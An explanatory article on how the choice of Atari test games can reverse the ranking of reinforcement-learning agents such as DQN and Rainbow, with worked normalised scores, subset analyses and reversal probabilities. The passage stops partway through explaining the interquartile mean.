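# How the ranking of reinforcement-learning agents depends on which games are tested

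## What does it mean to say that one game-playing agent beats another?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers test agents on a suite, a fixed collection of games or tasks, and rank them by an aggregate score, a single number that summarises an agent's results over many games. The agent with the higher score ranks first. Running a full suite takes a lot of computation, so many comparisons cover only a subset of the games, and two agents can swap places when the subset changes, which is called a ranking reversal. The best-known suite consists of video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, and two of the best-known agents on it are DQN and its successor Rainbow.

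### Learning from the score

At each step, an agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, which may be zero. In an Atari game, the observation is the screen image, the action is a joystick movement with or without the fire button, and the reward is normally the change in the player's score. The agent isn't told which move was right, so it has to work out which earlier moves led to the points it gets later. It also has to keep trying unfamiliar moves to find out whether they raise the score. An episode is one game from start to finish, often up to the loss of the last life.

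Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2013), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, introduced software that connects an agent to an emulator of the Atari 2600 console and gives access to hundreds of games. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, explained that these games make a good test because they are varied enough to demand general competence, people find them interesting and hard, and commercial designers wrote them long ago, with no learning algorithm to promote. Human players' scores also help show what counts as a good score. According to Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, the 2013 paper had 2,295 citations by March 2022, while the next most cited of the comparable benchmarks they listed had 610.

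Much of that popularity goes back to DQN, the Deep Q-Network. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a neural network that takes in the last four screen images, shrunk and in grey, and puts out one number per joystick action. Each number estimates the total future reward after that action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and now and then a random one. It also keeps a memory of its most recent experience, a million frames long. Training draws random batches from this memory and moves each estimate towards a target:

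reward received + γ × highest estimate for the next screen

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Two years later, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues extended the test from seven games to 49. They also computed the target with a second copy of the network, which they refreshed only at intervals to keep the target stable for a while. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched off the memory.

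Other researchers soon published improvements to DQN, and Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six of them in one agent:

- Double Q-learning picks the best next action with one copy of the network and values it with the other, which counters DQN's tendency to overestimate.
- Prioritised replay draws more often on memories where the network's prediction was far off.
- Dueling networks estimate separately how good a situation is and how much each action adds to it.
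- Multi-step learning counts the real rewards of several steps (three, in Rainbow) before it falls back on an estimate.
- Distributional learning predicts the whole spread of possible future rewards, where DQN predicts only the average.
- Noisy networks add random noise inside the network, at a strength that training adjusts, and this replaces DQN's occasional random moves.

### From training runs to a ranking

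"Rainbow beats DQN" is a claim about two columns of scores, one for each agent. Each agent trains alone, on one game at a time, and the two never play against each other.

Comparisons between agents are based on runs, where a run is one complete training of an agent on one game. Two runs with identical settings end with different scores because the network's starting weights, some of the agent's moves and the draws from its memory are random. Machado and colleagues trained DQN and an older method, Sarsa with hand-designed screen features, several times on each of five games. On Beam Rider, DQN averaged 4,687 points and Sarsa 2,098, with standard deviations across runs of 704 and 508, so there is little doubt that DQN was ahead. On Seaquest, the averages were 1,397 and 1,340, with standard deviations of 215 and 245, so training each agent just once could easily have put Sarsa ahead.

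Some error bars in this literature show how much a trained agent's score varies from one play to the next, rather than how much it would vary if the agent were trained again. Those in the 2015 DQN paper, for example, show the spread over 30 evaluation episodes. In 2013, Bellemare and colleagues could run 30 trials per game because the older methods they tested needed less computation.

Averaging over runs gives a raw score for each game. Raw scores from different games do not belong in one average, though: in the 2013 DQN paper a human expert scored 31 points at Breakout and 28,010 at Seaquest, and Seaquest would drown out everything else. Researchers therefore convert each raw score to a human-normalised score, on which random play is 0 and a reference human is 1 (or 100%):

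human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In Breakout, random play scored 1.2 points, the human 31 and DQN 168. DQN's normalised score is its gain over random play divided by the human's gain, which is (168 − 1.2) / (31 − 1.2) = 166.8 / 29.8, or about 5.6.

A score of 1 on this scale is a particular person's result on a particular occasion. In 2013 it was the expert's median result after about two hours with each game. In 2015 it was the result of a professional games tester who played without sound. Castro (2025) notes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that "human" in today's normalised scores still means that tester. The human score also determines how much a point counts in each game. With the 2013 scores, 30 extra points at Breakout count as much as 27,900 at Seaquest.

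The table below applies the formula to the raw scores that Mnih and colleagues published in 2013 for DQN and two earlier methods. Sarsa here learns from a different set of features, which researchers designed by hand to describe the screen. Contingency adds learned information about which parts of the screen the player controls.

| Game | Sarsa | Contingency | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
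| Breakout | 0.13 | 0.16 | 5.60 |
| Enduro | 0.35 | 0.43 | 1.28 |
| Pong | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2.32 |
| Q\*bert | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Seaquest | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Space Invaders | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| **Mean** | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.43 |
| **Median** | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

DQN passes the human on three games, Breakout, Enduro and Pong. (*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits it with human-level play on six. Six is the number of games on which it outperformed all earlier methods.)

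The bottom two rows give each agent's mean and median scores. Both rank DQN first, Contingency second and Sarsa third, but DQN's mean is well above human level, while its median, the middle value of the seven, is about halfway between random play and the human. Breakout alone accounts for more than half of the sum of DQN's seven scores. Hessel and colleagues relied mainly on the median because, on the larger suite, the mean is dominated by a few games such as Atlantis, where agents score orders of magnitude more than people. Many recent papers use a compromise, the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores.

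The last step is to rank the agents by their aggregate scores. Rainbow reached a median of 223% on 57 games and DQN reached 79%, so Rainbow ranks above DQN. Hessel and colleagues took the DQN figure from a third paper because the DQN team had not published scores for all 57 games. Rainbow ranks higher on the suite as a whole, but DQN did better on two of the games, measured over the full course of training.

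### How far two rankings agree

With more than two agents, changing the games can reorder part of a ranking and leave the rest unchanged. Kendall's tau measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of agents that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones.

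The three agents in the table make three pairs. The order by raw score is DQN (168), Contingency (6), Sarsa (5.2) at Breakout, and DQN (581), Sarsa (271), Contingency (268) at Space Invaders. DQN scores higher than Contingency and Sarsa in both games, so two pairs keep the same order. The third pair, Contingency and Sarsa, reverses. Tau is therefore (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33.

With only three agents, tau has just four possible values (1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1), so swapping two agents changes it a lot. Tau also ignores how far apart the agents' scores are. Contingency and Sarsa are three points apart at Space Invaders, where the human scored 3,690, and another run of either agent might well have closed the gap. Yet their swap counts as much as one between agents hundreds of points apart.

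### Which games?

The original plan for the Arcade Learning Environment used separate games for tuning and testing agents. Bellemare and colleagues chose their hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) using five games: Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They then tested the agents on 50 other randomly chosen games. The reasoning, as in the rest of machine learning, is that a general agent should do well on games for which nobody tuned it.

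Machado and colleagues found in 2018 that later work had not consistently used separate games for tuning. Some researchers chose hyperparameters on the entire suite, and others chose them separately for each game. They warned that, with only about 60 games available, methods could come to fit those games and little else. By 2025, Castro described separate tuning games as less common, with papers using a single set of games both to tune agents and to report results. Aggregate scores from such a set reflect tuning effort as well as the learning method, and they are weak evidence about how the agents being compared would do on a new game.

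Meanwhile, the number of different game sets grew. Aitchison and colleagues listed the subsets used in several well-known papers and found no standard one. The table combines entries from their list with the larger sets.

| Where researchers used it | Number of games | Which games |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2013 | 7 | Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest, Space Invaders |
| DQN, 2015 | 49 | games for which earlier methods had published results |
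| Compress and Control, 2015 | 3 | Freeway, Pong, Q\*bert |
| A3C, 2016 | 5 | the 2013 DQN games without Enduro and Seaquest |
| Hard exploration, 2016 | 7 | Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris, Venture |
| Rainbow, 2017 | 57 | the standard suite |
| Agent57, "challenging" set, 2020 | 10 | the hard-exploration games plus Beam Rider, Pong and Skiing |
| Atari 100k, 2020 | 26 | a subset for agents with very little training |

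Researchers choose some sets of test games to study a particular question. In the hard-exploration games, rewards are rare or far off. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a player must carry out many actions before scoring any points, and random moves almost never produce the right sequence. Many agents do no better there than random play. Researchers who work on exploration have good reason to test on these games, and others have good reason to leave them out. The seven hard-exploration games and the seven games in the 2013 DQN paper have no game in common, so an agent whose one strength is exploration could look outstanding on the first set and ordinary on the second.

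Other choices depend on money and time. Hessel and colleagues needed about ten days per game on one graphics processor to train Rainbow for the standard 200 million frames. Running all 57 games just once would therefore take 13,680 processor-hours. When Aitchison and colleagues checked the website Papers with Code, only one of the 17 algorithms with full 57-game results came from a group outside Google or DeepMind. To reduce the computation needed, they proposed Atari-5, a set of five games selected statistically to predict the median score over the whole suite.

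Atari 100k, which Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2020, reduces computation by limiting training to 400,000 frames, just under two hours of play. By comparison, Machado and colleagues calculate that 200 million frames amount to about 38 days. Atari 100k differs from the standard suite in both the games and the amount of training. An agent that learns quickly and then levels off can lead on the short test and trail on the long one, even if the games are the same.

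Most papers that use a subset of the games still report a human-normalised aggregate and rank one agent first. Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on several subsets and found that which agent ranks higher can depend on the subset a researcher picks.

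## Does the order of DQN and Rainbow change with the games?

The order of DQN and Rainbow changes on some sets of games. Castro trained each agent five times on each game and plotted the results with one row per subset of games. The left side of each row shows the two agents' interquartile means with 95% stratified bootstrap intervals, which reflect how much scores vary between runs. According to the caption, the ranking "can dramatically change depending on the subset of games chosen".

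Castro gives no table of the scores and does not say which agent wins on which subset, how many subsets reverse the order, or how the subsets were chosen. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the order of these two agents can reverse, but it does not show how often that happens. With five runs per game, a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the reversals. One game with extreme scores is also less likely to have decided the order under the interquartile mean than under an ordinary mean.

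### Which Rainbow, and which DQN?

Castro cites the 2017 Rainbow paper but does not name the software used for this comparison. It was probably Dopamine, a library of reinforcement-learning agents that Castro and colleagues released in 2018, because the other Atari experiments in Castro's paper used it.

If the Rainbow results come from the version released with Dopamine, they describe a smaller agent than the original. That version has prioritised replay, multi-step learning and distributional learning, but lacks double Q-learning, the dueling network and the noisy networks. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) calls this implementation partial, which is one reason it evaluates Rainbow afresh.

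The components missing from Dopamine's Rainbow affect the overall score less than the three it keeps. Hessel and colleagues trained six further versions of Rainbow, each with one component removed. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step learning lowered the median most, and the full agent beat both of those versions on 53 of 57 games. Distributional learning had the next largest effect. Removing double Q-learning or the dueling network barely changed the median, though it helped on some games and hurt on others. Removing noisy networks lowered the median, with large losses on several games and small gains elsewhere. Dopamine's Rainbow should therefore still beat DQN on most games, but it may not lose on the same games as the original.

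Published scores suggest that they are different games. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) lists scores for both Rainbows and DQN. It has two columns for Dopamine's version, and the table below uses the second, which has higher scores on all of these games except Bowling.

| Game | DQN | Dopamine's Rainbow | Original Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 3,358.6 | 3,228.8 | 14,198.5 |
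| Asterix | 6,011.6 | 18,366.6 | 428,200.3 |
| Asteroids | 1,629.3 | 1,483.5 | 2,712.8 |
| Beam Rider | 6,845.9 | 6,290.5 | 16,850.2 |
| Bowling | 42.4 | 42.9 | 30.0 |

Among the first 11 games in alphabetical order, DQN outscores the original Rainbow only at Bowling. It scores slightly lower than Dopamine's Rainbow at Bowling but higher at Assault, Asteroids and Beam Rider. Someone who tested on only those last three games would rank DQN above Dopamine's Rainbow and below the original, whichever average they used.

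The gap between the two Rainbows can't be attributed entirely to the missing components, because the test conditions also differ. Hessel and colleagues ended a training episode whenever the player lost a life, while Dopamine by default continues the episode. Dopamine also uses sticky actions, which Machado and colleagues proposed in 2018. A quarter of the time, the emulator repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one, which makes the games less predictable and often harder.

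DQN's score also varies between papers. At Alien it is 3,069.3 in the 2021 paper and 1,620.0 in the Rainbow paper, while at Atlantis it is 85,950 in the 2021 paper and 279,987 in the Rainbow paper. At Asteroids, the Rainbow paper's figure of 1,364.5 would put DQN behind Dopamine's Rainbow instead of ahead. Changes to DQN itself also matter. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) improved DQN significantly just by replacing its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, with a newer one, Adam. Rainbow already used Adam, so some of its lead over the older DQN may come from the optimiser rather than from Rainbow's six components.

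### The games where DQN leads

The Rainbow paper reports raw scores for 54 of the 57 games, all except James Bond, River Raid and Up'n Down. Hessel and colleagues tested the trained agents in two ways. With "no-op starts", each episode begins with up to 30 steps in which the agent does nothing. With "human starts", each episode begins from a position a human expert had reached. The table below lists every game on which DQN outscores Rainbow in at least one of the two tests.

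| Game | DQN, no-op | Rainbow, no-op | DQN, human | Rainbow, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 50.4 | 30.0 | 56.5 | 39.4 |
| Boxing | 88.0 | 99.6 | 70.3 | 54.9 |
| Robotank | 63.9 | 61.4 | 58.7 | 55.2 |
| Tennis | 12.2 | 0.0 | 11.1 | −2.2 |
| Venture | 163.0 | 5.5 | 136.0 | 45.0 |

DQN outscores Rainbow on four games with no-op starts and on five with human starts. No game is an exact tie, but a few are close. At Solaris, DQN scores 3,482.8 and Rainbow 3,560.3, and at Pong, where the maximum is 21, they score 19.5 and 20.9. Boxing has a different leader in each test, even though the trained agents are the same. Over the full course of training, DQN leads on only two games.

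These scores are weak evidence about any single game. Each is an average over 200 test episodes, which removes most of the luck of play, but the tables don't show how much scores vary between repeated training runs. That variation could easily account for the gap at Robotank.

Venture is more puzzling. Distributional learning alone scores 1,107 there, and an agent with prioritised replay and double Q-learning scores 863, so both far outscore Rainbow while using only one or two of its components. DQN with noisy networks scores 0. Perhaps noisy networks hurt Rainbow at Venture, in which case Dopamine's version, which has none, might well beat DQN there. But Rainbow's run may also have gone badly, and one score per agent isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

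Hessel and colleagues also tested each agent at regular intervals during training and, at the end, re-evaluated the snapshot that had scored highest. An agent whose performance swings up and down gains more from this rule than a steady one, and stopping training at a fixed point would give a lower score.

Finally, the tests did not use sticky actions. An Atari game without added randomness responds to the same moves in the same way every time, so an agent can do well partly by repeating sequences that worked in training. No-op starts disrupt this only a little. With human starts, which disrupt it more, Rainbow's median falls from 223% to 153% and DQN's from 79% to 68%. Hessel and colleagues interpret the gap between the two tests as a sign of how much an agent has overfit to its own past play. Rainbow still has a large lead, but a good part of it depends on where the episodes start.

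### The order on different sets of games

Normalising the no-op scores requires random and human scores, which the Rainbow paper omits. They appear in Ziyu Wang and colleagues' 2016 paper on dueling networks, also the source of the DQN scores. At Tennis, random play loses by 23.8 points and the human by 8.3, so DQN's normalised score is (12.2 + 23.8) / (−8.3 + 23.8) = 36 / 15.5, or 2.32. Rainbow's is (0 + 23.8) / 15.5, or 1.54. As a check, the same calculation over all 54 games gives medians of 0.79 for DQN and 2.27 for Rainbow, close to the published 79% and 223% for 57 games.

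The next table compares the two agents on the whole collection and on four subsets. Atari-5 consists of Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. The last row contains only the four games on which DQN leads with no-op starts.

| Set of games | Games DQN leads | Mean, DQN | Mean, Rainbow | Median, DQN | Median, Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 54 games | 4 | 2.33 | 7.66 | 0.79 | 2.27 |
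| DQN's 2013 set (7) | 0 | 2.56 | 4.89 | 0.97 | 2.47 |
| Atari-5 | 0 | 1.89 | 6.21 | 1.03 | 2.53 |
| Hard exploration (7) | 1 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Bowling, Robotank, Tennis, Venture | 4 | 2.25 | 1.92 | 1.26 | 0.79 |

Rainbow scores higher than DQN on every game in DQN's own 2013 set and in Atari-5, so no choice of average or human reference player could put DQN first on either set. Rainbow's lead is larger on Atari-5, where its mean is about 3.3 times DQN's, than on the 2013 set, where it is about 1.9 times. Much of the Atari-5 lead comes from Phoenix, where Rainbow has a normalised score of 16.6 and DQN has 1.2.

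DQN beats Rainbow on both the mean and the median of the four-game set, but nobody would choose those games without seeing the results first. The games' contributions are also uneven, with Robotank accounting for about 70% of DQN's total and Tennis for most of its lead over Rainbow.

DQN has the higher mean on 49 of the 1,431 possible pairs of games, or 3.4%. It can also lead on larger sets if the added games are ones where Rainbow's lead is small. If we start with the four games where DQN scores higher and add the others in order of Rainbow's margin, smallest first (Solaris, Skiing, Asteroids, Pong and so on), DQN's mean stays ahead up to 15 games. No set of 16 or more of these 54 games gives DQN the higher mean. Rainbow wins 11 of the 15 games, most of them by very little, but has the lower mean because it loses Tennis by more.

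So if these scores are representative, DQN would have the higher mean only if the games were chosen to favour it, or by chance in a very small set. This is compatible with Castro's reversals, which came from other runs, another summary of the scores and probably another version of Rainbow. Rainbow can also be the better agent on most games and still rank below DQN on a subset where DQN's few leads outweigh Rainbow's. The other 39 games don't affect that result, even if Rainbow leads in all of them.

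The hard-exploration set is different because researchers chose its seven games in 2016, before Rainbow existed and for reasons unrelated to this comparison. Rainbow leads on six of the seven and has the higher mean, but DQN has the higher median, 0.094 against 0.081. DQN's median is its result at Gravitar, and Rainbow's is its result at Montezuma's Revenge. Both are close to random play and differ only slightly. If DQN had scored below 430 points at Gravitar instead of 473, Rainbow would have led on the median too. Another training run could easily make that much difference, so the reversal is weak evidence of which agent explores better. Even so, a researcher who got these results on exploration games alone and reported the median, as is usual, would have ranked DQN first.

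## Why can adding or removing games reverse the winner?

When researchers compare two agents by their mean scores, the order depends only on the per-game differences. A per-game difference is one agent's normalised score on a game minus the other agent's score on the same game. For agents A and B on n games,

A's mean − B's mean = (difference on game 1 + difference on game 2 + … + difference on game n) / n

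because subtracting one average from another over the same games is the same as averaging the subtractions. A ranks first if the sum is positive, and B ranks first if it is negative. Adding or removing a game adds or removes one term.

### When a reversal is possible

Suppose agent A has a higher mean score than agent B on the full suite. Removing games can reverse the winner exactly when B scores higher on at least one game. If B does, it wins on the subset containing only that game. If A is ahead or level on every game, B can't have the higher mean on any subset.

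Aitchison and colleagues proved that an agent that scores at least as well as another on every game cannot fall behind it under any weighted sum of the scores, as long as no weight is negative. But the two agents will tie on a subset of the games that leaves out every game on which the first scores higher.

Suppose agent A has a higher mean score than agent B over n games. A's total lead, the sum of A's score minus B's on each game, is n times its lead in the mean. Removing one game puts B ahead only if A's lead on that game is larger than this total, and adding one game puts B ahead only if B's lead on the new game is larger than this total. If A's mean is 0.2 higher, B needs a lead of more than 1.0 on the new game when there are already five games, and more than 5.2 when there are already 26.

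The real scores in the table show that adding Phoenix to the four games on which DQN leads Rainbow with no-op starts reverses the winner. The differences are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Game | DQN | Rainbow | Rainbow − DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Phoenix | 1.19 | 16.63 | +15.44 |
| Robotank | 6.34 | 6.08 | −0.26 |
| Tennis | 2.32 | 1.53 | −0.79 |
| Venture | 0.14 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
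| **Mean of all five** | 2.04 | 4.86 | +2.82 |
| **Mean without Phoenix** | 2.25 | 1.92 | −0.33 |

Rainbow loses four games out of five and still has more than twice DQN's mean. Without Phoenix, DQN is ahead.

Removing one task can also change the winner on a benchmark that wasn't designed to produce a reversal, unlike these five games, which were easy to choose once the results were known. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) recalculated the ranking on Long Range Arena, a set of tasks for neural networks that process long inputs. Leaving out a task about tracing paths in images put a different model first, and leaving out a task about nested lists put a third model first.

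### How likely a reversal is on a random subset

Suppose someone picks n games at random from a suite of N, with every subset of that size equally likely. Let d be the mean of the N per-game differences and s their standard deviation. A is ahead on the full suite, so d is positive.

A's lead averages d over all possible subsets of n games, but it varies from subset to subset. If the n games were drawn independently, the standard deviation of the lead would be s/√n. But a subset can't contain the same game twice, so large subsets share most of their games and their results vary less. This multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 − n/N), which reaches zero when the subset is the whole suite of N games.

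If the leads follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, the probability that B comes out ahead is roughly

Φ( −d√n / (s√(1 − n/N)) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

With N = 57, d = 0.2 and s = 1.0, d√n is 0.447 for five games and s√(1 − n/N) is 0.955. Their ratio is 0.468, and Φ(−0.468) is about 32%. For 26 games, the ratio is 1.020 / 0.737 = 1.383, and Φ(−1.383) is about 8%. The table shows results for other values of n and d, with s = 1.0.

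| Games in the subset | d = 0.1 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 32% | 12% |
| 10 | 36% | 24% | 4% |
| 26 | 24% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 40 | 12% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Only the ratio of d to s matters, so a large average lead can be as easy to overturn as a small one if the agent's results are also more uneven. The formula treats the score on each game as exact, so luck in the training runs adds a further chance of reversal.

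### When the formula fails

The approximation is poor when a few differences are far larger than the rest. For example, on the 54 games with published no-op scores, Rainbow's mean lead over DQN is 5.33 and the standard deviation of the differences is 11.7. The formula gives DQN a 14% chance of having the higher mean on five random games, but counting the actual subsets gives about 0.1%. For pairs of games, the formula gives 26% and the true figure is 3.4%.

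The formula overestimates here because all the extreme differences favour Rainbow. Rainbow leads by 54.4 at Demon Attack and 51.1 at Asterix, while DQN's largest lead is 0.79. Rainbow's huge wins increase s, and because a bell curve is symmetric, a larger s implies huge wins for DQN too.

The formula can also underestimate the chance of a reversal. If A leads by 17 on one game and trails by 0.1 on each of the other 56, its mean lead is again 0.2 and s is about 2.27, so the formula gives a 42% chance of reversal on five games. But B wins every five-game subset that leaves out A's one good game, and 91% of subsets (52/57) do. Even with 26 games, B wins 54% of the time, twice the formula's estimate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend the interquartile mean to limit the effect of such outliers, but adding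 or removing games can also reverse rankings based on the interquartile mean or the median.

The formula also doesn't apply to subsets chosen by hand. Researchers often pick games of one type, and an agent that is ahead on one of them may well be ahead on most of the others. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compared the order of eight agents on each of the 57 Atari games with a consensus order, the one that agrees best with all 57 games on average. On 15 of the games, at least 8 of the 28 pairs of agents were in the opposite order from the consensus (a Kendall distance of at least 8). A subset with many of those 15 games could easily give a different order from the full suite.

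A researcher who picks games after seeing the results can do much better than chance at finding a set that favours a particular algorithm. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) describes a moderate random search through subsets of a continuous-control suite, in which agents control simulated bodies. The search found subsets, each as large as established benchmarks, that favoured different algorithms.

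### What makes a game favour one agent

One factor is how hard the rewards are to reach. To get the first reward in Montezuma's Revenge, a golden key, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a raised platform, go down another ladder, jump to avoid an enemy and climb a third ladder, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). DQN, which explores with occasional random moves, scored 0 after 200 million frames. If neither agent finds the key, their scores are equal, and adding the game shrinks the gap between their means without changing which agent is ahead. If one agent finds the key and explores further, it can gain a large lead.

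Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested how much exploration matters by changing only the exploration method and keeping the rest of the agent, Dopamine's Rainbow, the same. One of the methods was pseudo-counts, which *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) had used to make quick progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Venture. It adds a bonus for unfamiliar screens:

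training reward = game reward + β / √(pseudo-count)

The pseudo-count is an estimate of how often the agent has seen similar screens, and β sets the size of the bonus.

On Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a pseudo-count bonus scored 5,000 points, slightly more than the human score of 4,753, while random moves did poorly. On the five games that Bellemare and colleagues had set aside for tuning in 2013, the agent with the bonus did worse than the one without it on every game except Seaquest. The bonus distorts the reward, which lowers scores on games where exploration is easy. A single change to an agent can therefore raise its score on some games and lower it on others.

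Some of the bonus methods' advantage on Montezuma's Revenge probably comes from the researchers having tuned them on that game. The label "hard exploration" is also a poor guide to which agent will do best on a game. On the other hard-exploration games, Ali Taïga and colleagues saw no visible difference between random moves and the more sophisticated methods, and on Gravitar random moves did better by a significant margin.

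Games with a low maximum score tend to have the opposite effect, because good agents all get nearly the same score. In Pong, DQN and Rainbow both come close to the maximum. Rainbow leads by 0.04 on the normalised scale, and even a perfect player could lead DQN by only 0.04. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) gives the highest possible scores as 10 for Surround and 89 million for Video Pinball. The human score in Video Pinball is about 17,700, so an agent could in principle reach a normalised score of about 5,000. But a low maximum evens out the scores only if every agent gets close to it. Tennis also has a low maximum, but Rainbow falls well short of it, and DQN has its biggest lead over Rainbow in that game.

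A small gap between random play and the human reference score can also make a difference between agents look large. At Double Dunk, random play scores −18.55 and the human −16.4, so one unit on the normalised scale is 2.15 points. Rainbow's 6.3-point lead over DQN there becomes 2.93 on that scale, whereas the same lead at Pong would be 0.18. If the human had scored two points more at Double Dunk, Rainbow's normalised lead would be 1.52, with both agents' scores unchanged. The choice of human can change which agent leads on a set of games, even though it can't change which leads on any single game.

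Agents can also differ in what they are trained to maximize. DQN and Rainbow both clip rewards during training, so any reward above 1 counts as 1 and, as Castro points out, the agent can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. Clipping changes little in Pong, where every reward is already between −1 and 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, it teaches the agent to collect rewards often rather than collect large ones.

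van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, replaced clipping with a method called Pop-Art, which rescales the learning targets as training goes on. The new agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of 57 games, and so did worse on 25. The median difference was only +0.4%, while the mean difference was +34%. A different choice of games could easily have made clipping look better.

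### Components that help only on some games

The Rainbow paper shows the same pattern for parts of an agent. Hessel and colleagues trained versions of Rainbow that each had one component removed, and each version is in effect another agent to compare with the full one.

The agent without prioritised replay or multi-step learning can lead on at most four games, because the full agent won the other 53. It can have the higher mean on five random games only if they include at least one of those four. Since 69% of all five-game subsets include none of them, the chance of a reversal is at most 31%, however large the score differences are.

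The other four components are more uneven across games, and for three of them the results hint at why:

- Distributional learning helps mainly on games where the agent is near or above human level. It made no visible difference in the first 40 million frames of training.
- Dueling networks may help on games where the agent scores above 200% of the human level and hurt on games where it is below human level. A subset of difficult games could thus favour Rainbow without them.
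- Double Q-learning is meant to correct estimates that are too high, but Rainbow can only represent totals of clipped reward between −10 and 10. The true totals are often higher, so its estimates tend to be too low instead. Hessel and colleagues suggest that this limit already counteracts the usual overestimation.

Among the paper's simpler agents, Double DQN (DQN with double Q-learning) scores 33.3 at Freeway and 16,453 at Seaquest. The version that adds a dueling network scores 0.0 and 50,254. On the normalised scale, the dueling version scores 1.13 lower at Freeway and 0.81 higher at Seaquest, so Double DQN alone has the higher mean across the two games. The zero at Freeway may be the result of one bad training run, which the published scores can't rule out.

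The ranking also depends on how long the agents train. In the full-length tests, distributional DQN has a higher median score than the dueling agent, 164% against 151%. But *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) found that a dueling agent did significantly better than three distributional agents on Atari 100k, where training is short.

### Counting one skill twice

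An average gives every game the same weight, so a skill counts more when more games require it. If three games in a suite require the same skill, an agent that is good at it gets credit three times.

Alien and Ms. Pac-Man are near-duplicates. Both are maze games with very similar rules, and Aitchison and colleagues note that they differ mainly in their graphics. Scores on these two games were more closely correlated across the algorithms in their data than scores on any other pair.

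The table compares DQN with the dueling version of Double DQN, using the no-op scores.

| Game | Dueling agent − DQN |
|---|---|
| Alien | +0.41 |
| Solaris | −0.11 |
| Tennis | −0.46 |
| **Mean of these three** | −0.05 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | +0.48 |
| **Mean of all four** | +0.08 |

On the first three games, DQN has a slightly higher mean than the dueling agent. Adding Ms. Pac-Man puts the dueling agent ahead, even though this fourth game provides little new information about general ability. The dueling agent's strength in a maze game was already clear from Alien.

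Other benchmarks have the same problem. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of an image-recognition suite in which two tasks, counting objects and judging distance, use the same pictures, so those pictures count twice in the average.

Similar games don't always favour the same agent, though. Double DQN beats DQN at Alien by 3,748 points to 1,620 but loses to it at Ms. Pac-Man by 2,711 to 3,086. The correlation between the two games comes from algorithms of very different strength, so it is less useful for comparing two agents of similar strength.

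## What does the interquartile mean fix, and what does it hide?

Phoenix alone could put Rainbow ahead of DQN on a set of five games because the mean doesn't limit how much one game can contribute. The interquartile mean (IQM) limits this by averaging only the middle half of the scores. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) gives the usual reason for preferring the IQM, which is that Breakout, Boxing and Krull are relatively easy for agents and their high scores would inflate the mean.

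### Six summaries of the same scores

The table below contains invented normalised scores for two agents, X and Y, each trained twice on four games.

| Game | X, run 1 | X, run 2 | Y, run 1 | Y, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

The mean and the median both start from each game's average over its runs. X's game averages are 0.1, 0.5, 1.2 and 10, which gives a mean of 2.95 and a median of 0.85, halfway between the two middle values. Y's are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 2.2, which gives a mean of 1.10 and a median of 0.80.

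The IQM doesn't average by game first. It pools all the runs and sorts them. For M games and N runs per game,

IQM = (sum of the middle half of the M × N scores) / (M × N / 2)

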